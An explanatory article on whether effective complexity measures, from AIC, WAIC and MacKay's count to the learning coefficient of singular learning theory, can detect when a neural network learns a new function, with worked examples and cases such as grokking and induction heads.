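# Can effective complexity measures track when a neural network learns new functions?

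## What would it mean for a complexity measure to track learning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, an average of how badly the network predicts the examples it trains on. Developers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. The language model Pythia-1B has about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) analysed all 154 checkpoints.

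A complexity measure gives each checkpoint a number for how much of the network's capacity the trained solution uses. Such measures come from statistics, where people use them to choose between models. More recently, researchers have computed them at successive checkpoints, hoping that a jump in the number would mark when a network learns something new. This would be useful because nobody can write a test for every ability a network might pick up, and a complexity measure doesn't need one. Whether the idea works depends on what we mean by "complexity" and by "learning something new".

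### Likelihood, posterior and curvature

Most of these measures treat the network as a statistical model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. For a small example, let θ be the probability that a coin lands heads, and suppose that ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood of θ is the probability of those tosses under θ, θ⁷(1−θ)³, and it peaks at θ = 0.7. To turn the likelihood into a loss, we take minus its logarithm and divide by the number of tosses, which gives 0.61 at θ = 0.7, 0.69 at θ = 0.5 and 0.76 at θ = 0.9.

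Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the training loss of a network in the same way:

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here w is all the parameters, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer for that input, and n is the number of examples. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in machine learning, both have this form. The population loss is the same average taken over everything the data source could produce, instead of over these n examples.

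A prior is a distribution over parameters before any data are seen. For the coin, it might make every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to total one. After seven heads in ten tosses, the coin's posterior peaks at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000, it still peaks at 0.7, but the standard deviation is 0.014.

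The posterior peaks more sharply when the loss has higher curvature at its minimum, meaning that the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every parameter direction. For the loss L(a, b) = a² + 100b², the Hessian has 2 and 200 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving a by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01, while moving b by the same amount raises it by 1, so the data constrain b much more tightly than a.

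The Fisher information matrix also measures curvature, but of the model's predictions rather than of its fit to the observed outcomes. It gives, to second order, the rate at which the predictions change as the parameters move. For a single coin toss it is 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and about 11 at θ = 0.9. If seven of ten tosses are heads, the Hessian and the Fisher information are both about 4.8 at the best fit, θ = 0.7. At θ = 0.9, a poor fit, the Hessian is about 31 while the Fisher information is about 11. For a language model, Ji and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of the trained model and those of a slightly altered copy. This divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and the Fisher matrix is its Hessian at the point where the alteration is zero.

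### Why counting parameters overstates complexity

da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, work through a model with two parameters, f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, whose observations carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². Only the product of the parameters affects the output. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all compute 6x, as does every other point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 6, and no amount of data can choose between them.

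The Fisher matrix shows the same thing. Its rows are (θ₂², θ₁θ₂) and (θ₁θ₂, θ₁²), multiplied by Σx²/σ². The determinant is θ₁²θ₂² − θ₁²θ₂² = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. At (2, 3), the curvature is zero in the direction (2, −3), which runs along the curve of equivalent settings. In the perpendicular direction (3, 2), it is 13 times Σx²/σ². The model has two parameters but only one degree of freedom, and it can represent the same functions as f(x) = wx.

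Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular for reasons similar to those in the toy case. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. For common types of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights does the same.

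Counting curved directions instead of parameters gives the right answer, one, at most points of the product model, but it fails at the origin. If the true slope is zero, then (0, 0) is a perfect solution and every entry of the Fisher matrix there is zero, so the count is zero. Yet moving both parameters away from zero together raises the loss, as the fourth power of the distance. Classical formulas for the effective number of parameters rely on curvature, whereas the learning coefficient remains well defined at such points. It is an exponent for how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks.

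Lau and colleagues also give empirical reasons to distrust the raw parameter count, because engineers can prune many parameters from a trained network or train a smaller network to imitate it. A simpler problem for tracking learning is that the count is the same at every checkpoint.

### Three meanings of learning a new function

Someone who claims that a network learned a new function between two checkpoints may mean that its loss fell, that its behaviour on some test changed, or that a mechanism formed inside it. The fall in loss is the weakest evidence, because a new function is a computation the network did not perform before, and loss also falls when a network refines predictions it was already making.

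A network can also gain an ability while its loss curve barely changes. A language model's loss is an average over every kind of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly. In this theory, the model learns the skills at different times because some are rarer in the data than others, so the overall loss falls smoothly.

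Their main case is the induction head. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention heads move information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences, so after A B C, it completes a second A B with C. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss showed a small bump in that period, while a score designed to measure the ability itself, the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, changed abruptly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that context reduced the loss by under 0.15 nats (a unit of log loss) before the change and by about 0.4 after it.

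Measured behaviour is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the metric. If a ten-token answer scores only when every token is right, a steady rise in per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% takes the score from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden abilities in language models were artefacts of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this argument on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Under both metrics, performance still rose above chance only once the pre-training loss had dropped below a threshold. This is evidence against the sudden rise being purely an artefact, though the Brier score had also been improving before the threshold, so something was changing while the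 models still did no better than guessing.

To show that a mechanism has formed, researchers must intervene on the network. A probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activity, can only establish a correlation. Researchers can use patching to test whether a component has a causal role. In Kendiukhov's example, a researcher runs a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and stores one component's output, then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component has a causal role.

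The three kinds of evidence separate most clearly in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but gets unseen cases right only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the finished network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles, at five particular frequencies. They then used those frequencies to compute two extra losses over the course of training. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the circle method works alone. The excluded loss removes them and measures how well the network can do on its training data by memorising.

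| Epochs (passes through the data) | Training loss | Test loss | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Memorisation; the five frequencies are unused |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Circle method forms; excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Weight decay, a rule that shrinks parameters, removes the memorised solution |

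Learning was over by epoch 1,400 if measured by training loss, took place over the next 8,000 epochs if measured by the mechanism, and came after that if measured by performance on unseen sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned other group operations, of which modular addition is one example. These networks are tiny and each learned a single task, and Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative results hold for large-scale pretraining.

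A larger model trained on ordinary text does develop the mechanism before the behaviour. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, from three random starts. Attention heads that pick out a word's grammatical partners appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs began to rise only afterwards. When the researchers penalised this kind of attention throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities never emerged, which is good evidence that they depend on it. However, the strength of the attention pattern did not predict grammatical accuracy across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, so the link is looser than the penalty experiment alone suggests.

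A network's mechanisms can also change without the network learning a new function. Barez and colleagues cite work in which different components took over an algorithm while the network kept computing the same function. They also cite a controlled study in which many heads gradually became induction-like, and the sum of their contributions produced a sharp change in behaviour. A measure computed on any one of those heads would have been accurate if it showed no jump.

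### Four tests for a tracking measure

The claim that a measure tracks learning is too loose to check, because there are so many things to track. It splits into four narrower claims, and a measure can satisfy some but not others.

A measure has *sensitivity* if it shows a complexity jump when the network learns a new function. A complexity jump is a change between nearby checkpoints that is large relative to the scatter in the estimate. If repeated estimates at one checkpoint differ by 5, a change of 3 between two checkpoints could be scatter alone. In the grokking experiment, the training loss is not sensitive, because it stays flat for 8,000 epochs while the circle method forms. The jump can be upward or downward. Chen and colleagues tracked the intrinsic dimension of BERT, an estimate of how many dimensions its internal representations fill. It fell for most of training, rose abruptly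 between the appearance of the grammatical attention heads and the gain in grammatical accuracy, then fell again.

A measure that moves all the time would pass that test trivially, so a measure also needs *specificity*, meaning that it should stay still when the network learns nothing new. In the grokking experiment, the sum of squared weights falls smoothly while the circle method forms and sharply when test loss drops, but weight decay pushes that sum down whether or not the network is learning anything. Specificity is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires a stretch of training in which nothing new appears, and a set of benchmarks can only show that none of the abilities it covers has changed. Controls help. Chen and colleagues checked whether the sudden changes in BERT only meant that the optimiser was taking longer steps by replotting the results against the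 size of the weights, the distance from the starting point and the length of the path travelled, and the changes were still abrupt.

*Timing* concerns whether the measure moves before, during or after the learning, which depends on the event used as a reference point. In the grokking experiment, a jump at epoch 5,000 would be late relative to the training loss, on time relative to the mechanism and early relative to the test loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore recommends plotting several reference points together, including training loss, test loss and the causal strength of the circuit. Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely a change can be dated. Publicly released BERT runs broadly agree with the sequence that Chen and colleagues found, but their checkpoints are too far apart to date the spike in grammatical attention.

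A measure that changes before the network's behaviour does might serve as a warning, but only if someone can read it before knowing what comes next. Nanda and colleagues could compute their restricted loss only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network, and they say they have no way to predict when the transition will come. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective, including the evidence for the learning coefficient.

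The last test is *attribution*, or whether the measure identifies what the network learned. Restricted loss passes because its definition contains the algorithm, but this also makes it useless for a function nobody has yet described. General complexity measures apply to any network at any checkpoint, but Ji and colleagues point out that geometry alone cannot show which computation underlies a change. Computing the measure for a single component, or on a single kind of text, narrows the possibilities, and interventions can then test those that remain. Ji and colleagues therefore used interventions alone to find the components Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, and only then checked whether the geometry of those components changed at the same checkpoints as their causal effect.

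## How do classical statistics count effective parameters?

A model predicts its training data better than new data, and the gap widens as the model becomes more flexible. Statisticians first counted effective parameters to estimate this gap, so they could compare a large model with a small one without collecting more data. Each count depends on assumptions about the model, and neural networks violate many of them.

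### AIC and Takeuchi's correction

Suppose someone estimates a mean from n measurements whose noise has variance 1. The sample mean misses the true mean slightly because it fits some of the noise. This raises the log-likelihood of the sample by ½ on average, and the same error lowers the log-likelihood of a second sample of the same size by ½. The training data therefore overstate the fit by 1. In a regular model with k parameters and plenty of data, this happens in each of k directions, so the overstatement is k. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, corrects for it:

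AIC = −2 log p(data | ŵ) + 2k

Here ŵ is the setting with the highest likelihood, and a lower AIC is better. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, fitting θ improves the log-likelihood by 0.82 over assuming a fair coin. This is less than the penalty of 1, so the fair coin has the lower AIC. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the improvement is 82, so the biased coin has the lower AIC.

This derivation assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. Suppose the measurements have variance 4, but the model's variance is still fixed at 1. Fitting the mean now gains 2 on the training sample and loses 2 on a new one, so one parameter counts as 4. Kei Takeuchi's 1976 criterion covers such cases by replacing k with tr(IJ⁻¹), where J is the Hessian of the population loss and I is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient across examples. If the model is correct, I equals J and the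 trace is k. In the example, J is 1 and I is 4, so the trace is 4.

Neither criterion helps much with tracking. The k in AIC is the same at every checkpoint, so AIC changes only when the training loss does. Takeuchi's trace could change, but it requires the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if any eigenvalue is zero.

### The trace of the smoothing matrix

Another way to count parameters is to measure how strongly the predictions depend on the labels. In many methods the predictions are ŷ = Sy, where y is the list of training labels and S, the smoothing matrix, depends only on the inputs. The i-th diagonal entry of S is how much prediction i changes when label i rises by one. The sum of these entries, the trace, is the effective number of parameters. If a method always predicts the average of all n labels, each entry is 1/n and the trace is 1. For ordinary linear regression on k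 independent inputs, the trace is k.

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖², where X holds the inputs and α sets the penalty. A rotation splits the problem into independent directions, each with a singular value d that measures how much the inputs vary along it. In one direction the problem is to minimise (y − dw)² + αw². The solution is w = dy/(d² + α), so the prediction is d²/(d² + α) times the label. With four directions and a penalty of 1:

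| Squared singular value | Share of the label in the prediction | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 2.49 | 2.07 |

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) sets out three versions of the effective parameter count. The trace of S comes from the covariance between predictions and labels, the trace of SSᵀ from the variance of the predictions, and the trace of 2S − SSᵀ from the expected training error. All three equal k in ordinary regression. For this ridge model, which has four parameters, they are 2.49, 2.07 and 2.92, so even a linear model doesn't have a single effective number of parameters. The derivations assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere and that S doesn't depend on the labels. A neural network violates the second assumption because the labels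 affect the features it learns.

### MacKay's well-determined parameters

In 1992 David MacKay proposed a Bayesian count that gives the same 2.49 in the ridge example. He gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α. In a direction where the data contribute curvature h, the posterior variance is 1/(h + α), so the data reduce the variance by a fraction h/(h + α). MacKay's count is the sum of these fractions. In the ridge example with noise of variance 1, h is the squared singular value. The variance falls from 1 to 0.01 in the first direction but only to 0.91 in the last, so the data determine the first weight almost completely and the last hardly at all.

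For a neural network, h runs over the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the total training loss. The interpretation assumes the posterior is roughly Gaussian around a single minimum. A zero eigenvalue contributes zero, so the count stays finite where Takeuchi's fails. However, the count depends on choices unrelated to what the network has learned. Lowering the penalty in the example to 0.01 raises the count to 3.90, and doubling the data at the original penalty raises it to 2.78.

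The count is also unreliable partway through training, when the network is not at a minimum and its Hessian usually has some negative eigenvalues. With a penalty of 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes −1 to the count, and the contribution falls without limit as the eigenvalue approaches −1. Tracking the count through training therefore requires discarding the negative eigenvalues or using the Fisher matrix, which has none.

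### BIC and where its approximation breaks

AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole dataset, averaged over the prior φ:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The Laplace approximation replaces the loss with a quadratic around its minimum ŵ, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer:

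F ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (k/2) log n + ½ log det H − (k/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ)

H is the Hessian of Lₙ. BIC keeps the two terms that grow with n and doubles them, giving 2nLₙ(ŵ) + k log n. The logarithm appears because each curved direction confines the parameter to a width proportional to 1/√n. On the log-likelihood scale, BIC's penalty per parameter is ½ log n, compared with 1 for AIC. BIC's penalty is therefore 1.15 per parameter for ten coin tosses and 3.45 for a thousand.

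If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero and the third term is minus infinity, although the true free energy is finite. In the product model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with a non-zero slope, only one direction is curved, so the penalty should be ½ log n, but BIC adds ½ log n for each of the two parameters. Including the prior's curvature in the Hessian fixes this case, because the flat direction then contributes a constant.

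Even with the prior included, the Laplace approximation fails in directions where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. In the model f(x) = w²x with a true slope of zero, the population loss rises in proportion to w⁴, so its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Substituting u = n^(1/4)w in the integral shows that the data confine w to a width proportional to n^(−1/4), and the free energy grows as ¼ log n. With 10,000 examples, this term is 2.3, whereas BIC gives 4.6 and the Laplace approximation with the prior included gives 0. MacKay's count has the same problem, since it treats w as undetermined when the eigenvalue is zero.

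### DIC and WAIC

Two later criteria get their counts from the posterior itself. The deviance information criterion (DIC), which Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses

p = 2 [log p(data | w̄) − average of log p(data | w)]

where w̄ is the posterior mean of the parameters and the average runs over the posterior. In a regular model with plenty of data, as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) explain in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, the average log-likelihood lies k/2 below its maximum, so p equals k. For the ridge example with noise of variance 1, p is 2.49 again.

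The posterior mean can be a poor summary of a singular model. In the product model, the parameters (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give the function 6x, but their average is (0, 0), which predicts zero for every input. The first term in DIC's count can then be far below the second, which makes the count negative.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) averages predictions instead of parameters. It adds V/n to the training loss of the averaged predictions, where V is the sum over examples of the posterior variance of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w). Differences between parameter settings that make the same predictions don't contribute to V, and computing V doesn't require inverting a matrix. In a regular model the posterior covariance is close to J⁻¹/n, so an example with gradient g contributes about gᵀJ⁻¹g/n. Summing over the examples gives tr(IJ⁻¹), which is Takeuchi's count. One can therefore see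 WAIC as extending his correction to models where J has no inverse.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, showed that WAIC matches the expected loss on new data, up to terms smaller than 1/n, in both singular and regular models. The result requires a bounded parameter space, among other conditions, and a further restriction on the loss when the model cannot represent the truth. He tested it on a network with three hidden units and 18 parameters, using 200 examples generated by a network with one hidden unit, so two of the units were superfluous. Averaged over 100 datasets, the error on new data was 0.026 above the best possible. The estimates of this excess were 0.028 from WAIC, −35 from DIC, and 0.042 from a DIC variant that uses the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. WAIC's effective parameter count,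 V, averaged about 15.8. Replacing V with the raw count of 18 would give an estimate of 0.039.

Watanabe also estimated the learning coefficient λ in this experiment, at about 5.6. The free energy of a singular model grows as λ log n, whereas BIC would use (k/2) log n, which is 9 log n here. Doubling λ makes it comparable to a parameter count and gives 11.2, compared with 15.8 for V. The two values differ because 2λ relates to the free energy and V to prediction error. They are equal in a regular model that contains the true distribution, but they need not rise and fall together in a neural network, so a jump in one isn't evidence of a jump in the other. Watanabe later devised a separate criterion, WBIC, to estimate the free energy of singular models.

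WAIC is a reliable estimate of the actual error only on average. Across the 100 datasets, its correlation with the actual error was −0.87, so WAIC tended to be highest on the datasets where the model's actual error was lowest. The correlation is negative because WAIC approximates the cross-validation error, and a theorem in the same paper shows that the cross-validation error and the actual error sum to nearly a constant.

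Another, more basic obstacle to using DIC or WAIC on checkpoints is that the posterior depends on the model, the prior and the data, but not on how far training has progressed. Getting a value for one checkpoint requires restricting the posterior to parameters near it, and Watanabe's theorems about the full posterior don't automatically apply to the restricted one.

### Effective counts in trained networks

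In exactly solvable networks, the effective parameter count can be far smaller than the raw count. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer. With 10 inputs and 50 hidden units, it has 550 parameters, but its Hessian has at most 10 non-zero eigenvalues. For a quadratic network with 10 inputs and at least 10 hidden units, the effective number is 65, which is the number of coefficients in a quadratic function of 10 variables without a constant term (10 linear and 55 second-order).

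Most work on effective parameter counts for larger networks has tried to explain double descent. In the traditional picture, adding parameters first lowers test error and then raises it, as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's count to the Hessian of trained networks and called it effective dimensionality. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and estimated the count from 100 Hessian eigenvalues, using only the training data. Among networks with near-zero training loss, the count rose and fell with test loss, and the widest networks had lower counts despite having more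 parameters.

They also tested whether the low-curvature directions were unused in a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving the parameters along the 500 lowest-curvature directions, by about half the length of the parameter vector, did not change the classification of any point. A move about 100 times smaller along the three highest-curvature directions shifted the decision boundary substantially.

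Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on how the parameters represent the function, so they compare only models that share a parameterisation. This restriction doesn't make comparisons between checkpoints fully reliable. In the product model, (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, but their curvatures are in the ratio 13 to 37. If the curvatures are 1.3 and 3.7 after scaling by the data, a penalty of 1 gives counts of 0.57 and 0.79. Training with weight decay moves parameters between settings that compute the same function, so the count could change when the function hasn't, which is a failure of specificity.

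Curth and colleagues raised a different objection, that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in ordinary linear regression. Without a penalty, it equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is the smaller of the number of examples and the number of parameters. Once the parameters outnumber the examples, it stays constant as more parameters are added, while test error keeps falling. Maddox and colleagues did find a count that mirrored double descent in a linear model, but their definition requires a positive penalty, which ordinary regression doesn't have.

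Their own count starts from the weights s(x) that a method gives the training labels when it predicts at input x. For any chosen set of m inputs, it is

p = (n/m) Σ ‖s(x)‖²

A method that averages the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so the count is n/k. On the training inputs, the formula equals the trace of SSᵀ. The formula can also be computed on test inputs, and the result can be very different. For example, a linear method that fits every training label exactly must give each example's own label a weight of 1, so its training count is always n, but it may still average over many labels on new inputs.

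Curth and colleagues used this count to re-examine well-known examples of double descent in decision trees, boosting (which adds trees in sequence) and linear regression. In the tree example, the original experimenters grew one tree until it could grow no deeper, then averaged more and more trees. The second fall in error began exactly at this switch, and switching at a different depth moved the peak. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the test count instead of the raw number of parameters, the familiar U shape returned in all three cases. They left neural networks as an open question.

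Different counts can also give very different values for the same small network. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) compares two counts on networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The first, generalised degrees of freedom (Ye, 1998), extends the trace of the smoothing matrix to any fitting method. To estimate it, Zhou and Landsittel flipped a few labels, refitted the network and measured how far the predictions moved with the labels. The second count is the drop in log-likelihood from the training data to held-out data, which approximates AIC's k when AIC's assumptions hold.

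A network with 41 parameters had counts of 3.7 and 3.2 when it was given two yes-or-no inputs, which have only four possible combinations. A network with 101 parameters, fitted to 200 examples with eight continuous inputs and unrelated labels, had counts of 178 and 404. Both exceed the number of parameters, and the second also exceeds the number of examples. The counts were closer when the labels came from a network of the same form as the fitted one, and when weight decay was stronger. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that the likelihood-based count is meaningful only if the model describes the data adequately, and they prefer generalised degrees of freedom. However, calculating generalised degrees of freedom requires refitting the network many times, and the result describes the whole training procedure more than any one set of parameters.

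### Following a count through training

These experiments measured networks after training. Maddox and colleagues tracked effective dimensionality as they added data, but not from one training step to the next. The clearest attempt to track a classical count through training is *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024), which extends the train-and-test count to neural networks.

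A neural network's predictions are not a weighted sum of its training labels, so the formula for p does not apply directly. Jeffares and colleagues approximate each training update separately, treating the change in a prediction as linear in the change in the parameters. With squared loss, the change in the parameters is linear in the labels. Substituting each step into the next expresses every prediction as a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the initial network. These weights go into the formula for p. The approximation is accurate if the learning rate is small.

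They applied this to two cases of grokking: a polynomial regression task in which the weights grow late in training, and a digit-classification task in which the weights start unusually large and shrink. In both, the training count and the test count diverged as test error kept falling after the network had fitted its training data. When they changed the set-up so that generalisation came later, the divergence came later too. Because the weights grow in one task and shrink in the other, weight size alone cannot explain the result.

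These two small runs are good evidence that the counts are sensitive. They are weaker evidence about timing, because Jeffares and colleagues compared the counts with prediction error, not with a known mechanism inside the network. The divergence could occur while a mechanism forms, as the change in restricted loss did in the modular addition experiment, or only later, when the mechanism affects test error. The count could also change because the network is refining a function it already has, and neither task rules this out.

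The digit task may also be a poor guide to ordinary training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists effective parameters among several useful perspectives on learning that grokking has inspired, but points out that researchers produce grokking on other kinds of data by greatly scaling up the initial weights. Jeffares and colleagues' own comparison supports this. With standard initial weights, the digit classifier generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and didn't grok.

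Calculating the test count does not require test labels, but it does require the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every update. Saved checkpoints are therefore not enough, and Jeffares and colleagues expect the calculation to be impractical for very large networks without further approximations.

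## What does the learning coefficient measure that parameter counts miss?

The learning coefficient, λ, depends on the volume of parameter settings with nearly the lowest possible loss, so it remains meaningful even where the loss is flat to second order and curvature-based counts fail. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold.

### Volume near a minimum

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose population loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, as Lau and colleagues explain,

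V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. The one-parameter loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. The loss w⁴ has a flatter minimum and is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so its λ is lower, at 1/4.

The same calculation works for two parameters that each lie between −1 and 1. The loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε inside a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is below ε where |w₁| < √ε/w₂². Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ is 1/4. The loss u²v² is below ε where |uv| < √ε, which is a cross-shaped region around the two axes. Its area is 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε, so λ is 1/2, and the logarithm makes m equal to 2.

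| Loss | λ | m | Hessian at the origin | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 on the diagonal | 0.008% |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | Zero | 5.6% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | Zero | 19% |

In the first case, the Hessian is enough to determine λ, which is half the number of curved directions. In the other two, every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin, so it cannot distinguish the two minima, even though their low-loss areas differ more than threefold at this tolerance.

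When the true slope is zero, the loss of the product model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x is u²v², up to a constant factor. Counting curved directions wrongly gives zero in this case, while doubling λ gives the correct count of one. Doubling λ also gives one when the true slope is not zero, because only one direction is then curved.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) lists rules that make the learning coefficient λ easier to calculate. If two losses involve separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smaller of the two. Near a minimum with r curved directions, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into r squares plus a function of the remaining parameters. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, but the Hessian at the minimum contains no information about what the remaining parameters contribute.

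This contribution can be the whole of λ. A network with one input, three hidden units and one output has six weights. If the correct output is always zero, setting every weight to zero is a perfect solution, and the Fisher matrix there is zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ that covers this case. For a smooth activation function such as swish, λ is at most 1, so 2λ is at most 2. For networks with one input, the bound equals the exact values found in earlier research, but exact values for most networks remain unknown.

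In a regular model, the loss curves in all d parameter directions, so the learning coefficient λ is d/2. The strength of the curvature doesn't affect λ. For the loss a² + 100b², the area where the loss is below ε is πε/10, a tenth of the area for a² + b², but λ is 1 for both. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at a best solution, and the prior density there is positive, then λ is below d/2. The parameter count is therefore an upper limit on 2λ under such a prior. This limit can fail if the prior vanishes at the singular points. Watanabe gives the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics, as an example.

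Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction p of a space takes −log₂ p bits. Halving the loss tolerance ε multiplies the volume of the low-loss region by about 2^(−λ), so specifying that region takes about λ more bits. In a regular model this is d/2 bits, because each of the d parameters needs √2 times more precision, or half a bit. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, halving ε takes only a quarter of a bit, so one more bit reduces ε sixteenfold.

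### The free energy of a singular model

The volume of low-loss parameters determines how the free energy grows with the amount of data. With n examples, a parameter's total loss exceeds the best possible total by roughly n times its excess population loss. The posterior therefore concentrates on parameters whose excess population loss is around 1/n or less. The prior probability of this region is roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm gives the penalty in the free energy, λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

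Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the full result as

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

Here w₀ minimises the population loss, and Rₙ is a random term that does not grow with n. On the same scale, BIC is nLₙ(ŵ) + (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters.

The first terms differ because BIC uses ŵ, the setting that best fits the training data, instead of w₀. In a regular model that contains the truth, this lowers the first term by k/2 on average, which is negligible for large n. In a singular model the difference also stays bounded, but it can be much larger, and Watanabe advises against replacing w₀ with ŵ. In the second term, λ replaces k/2. BIC has no third term because m is always 1 in a regular model.

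For the product model with a true slope of zero and 10,000 examples, λ log n is 4.6 and log log n is 2.2. The penalty is their difference, 2.4, plus a bounded term, compared with 9.2 for BIC.

λ also depends on the data distribution, unlike the parameter count. In the model f(x) = w²x, λ is 1/4 if the true slope is zero. If the slope is 4, the best solutions are w = 2 and w = −2, where the loss is curved, so λ is 1/2. The same architecture can therefore have different λs for different functions, whereas k is 1 in both cases. A complexity measure could not track learning without this kind of difference.

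### WBIC and its temperature

The free energy formula can't be used directly on real data, because λ depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's solution was the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which averages the total training loss nLₙ(w) over a modified posterior. This posterior raises the likelihood to the power β, the inverse temperature, which WBIC sets to 1/log n. For 10,000 examples, β is 0.11, so the modified posterior is about as spread out as an ordinary posterior from 1,086 examples.

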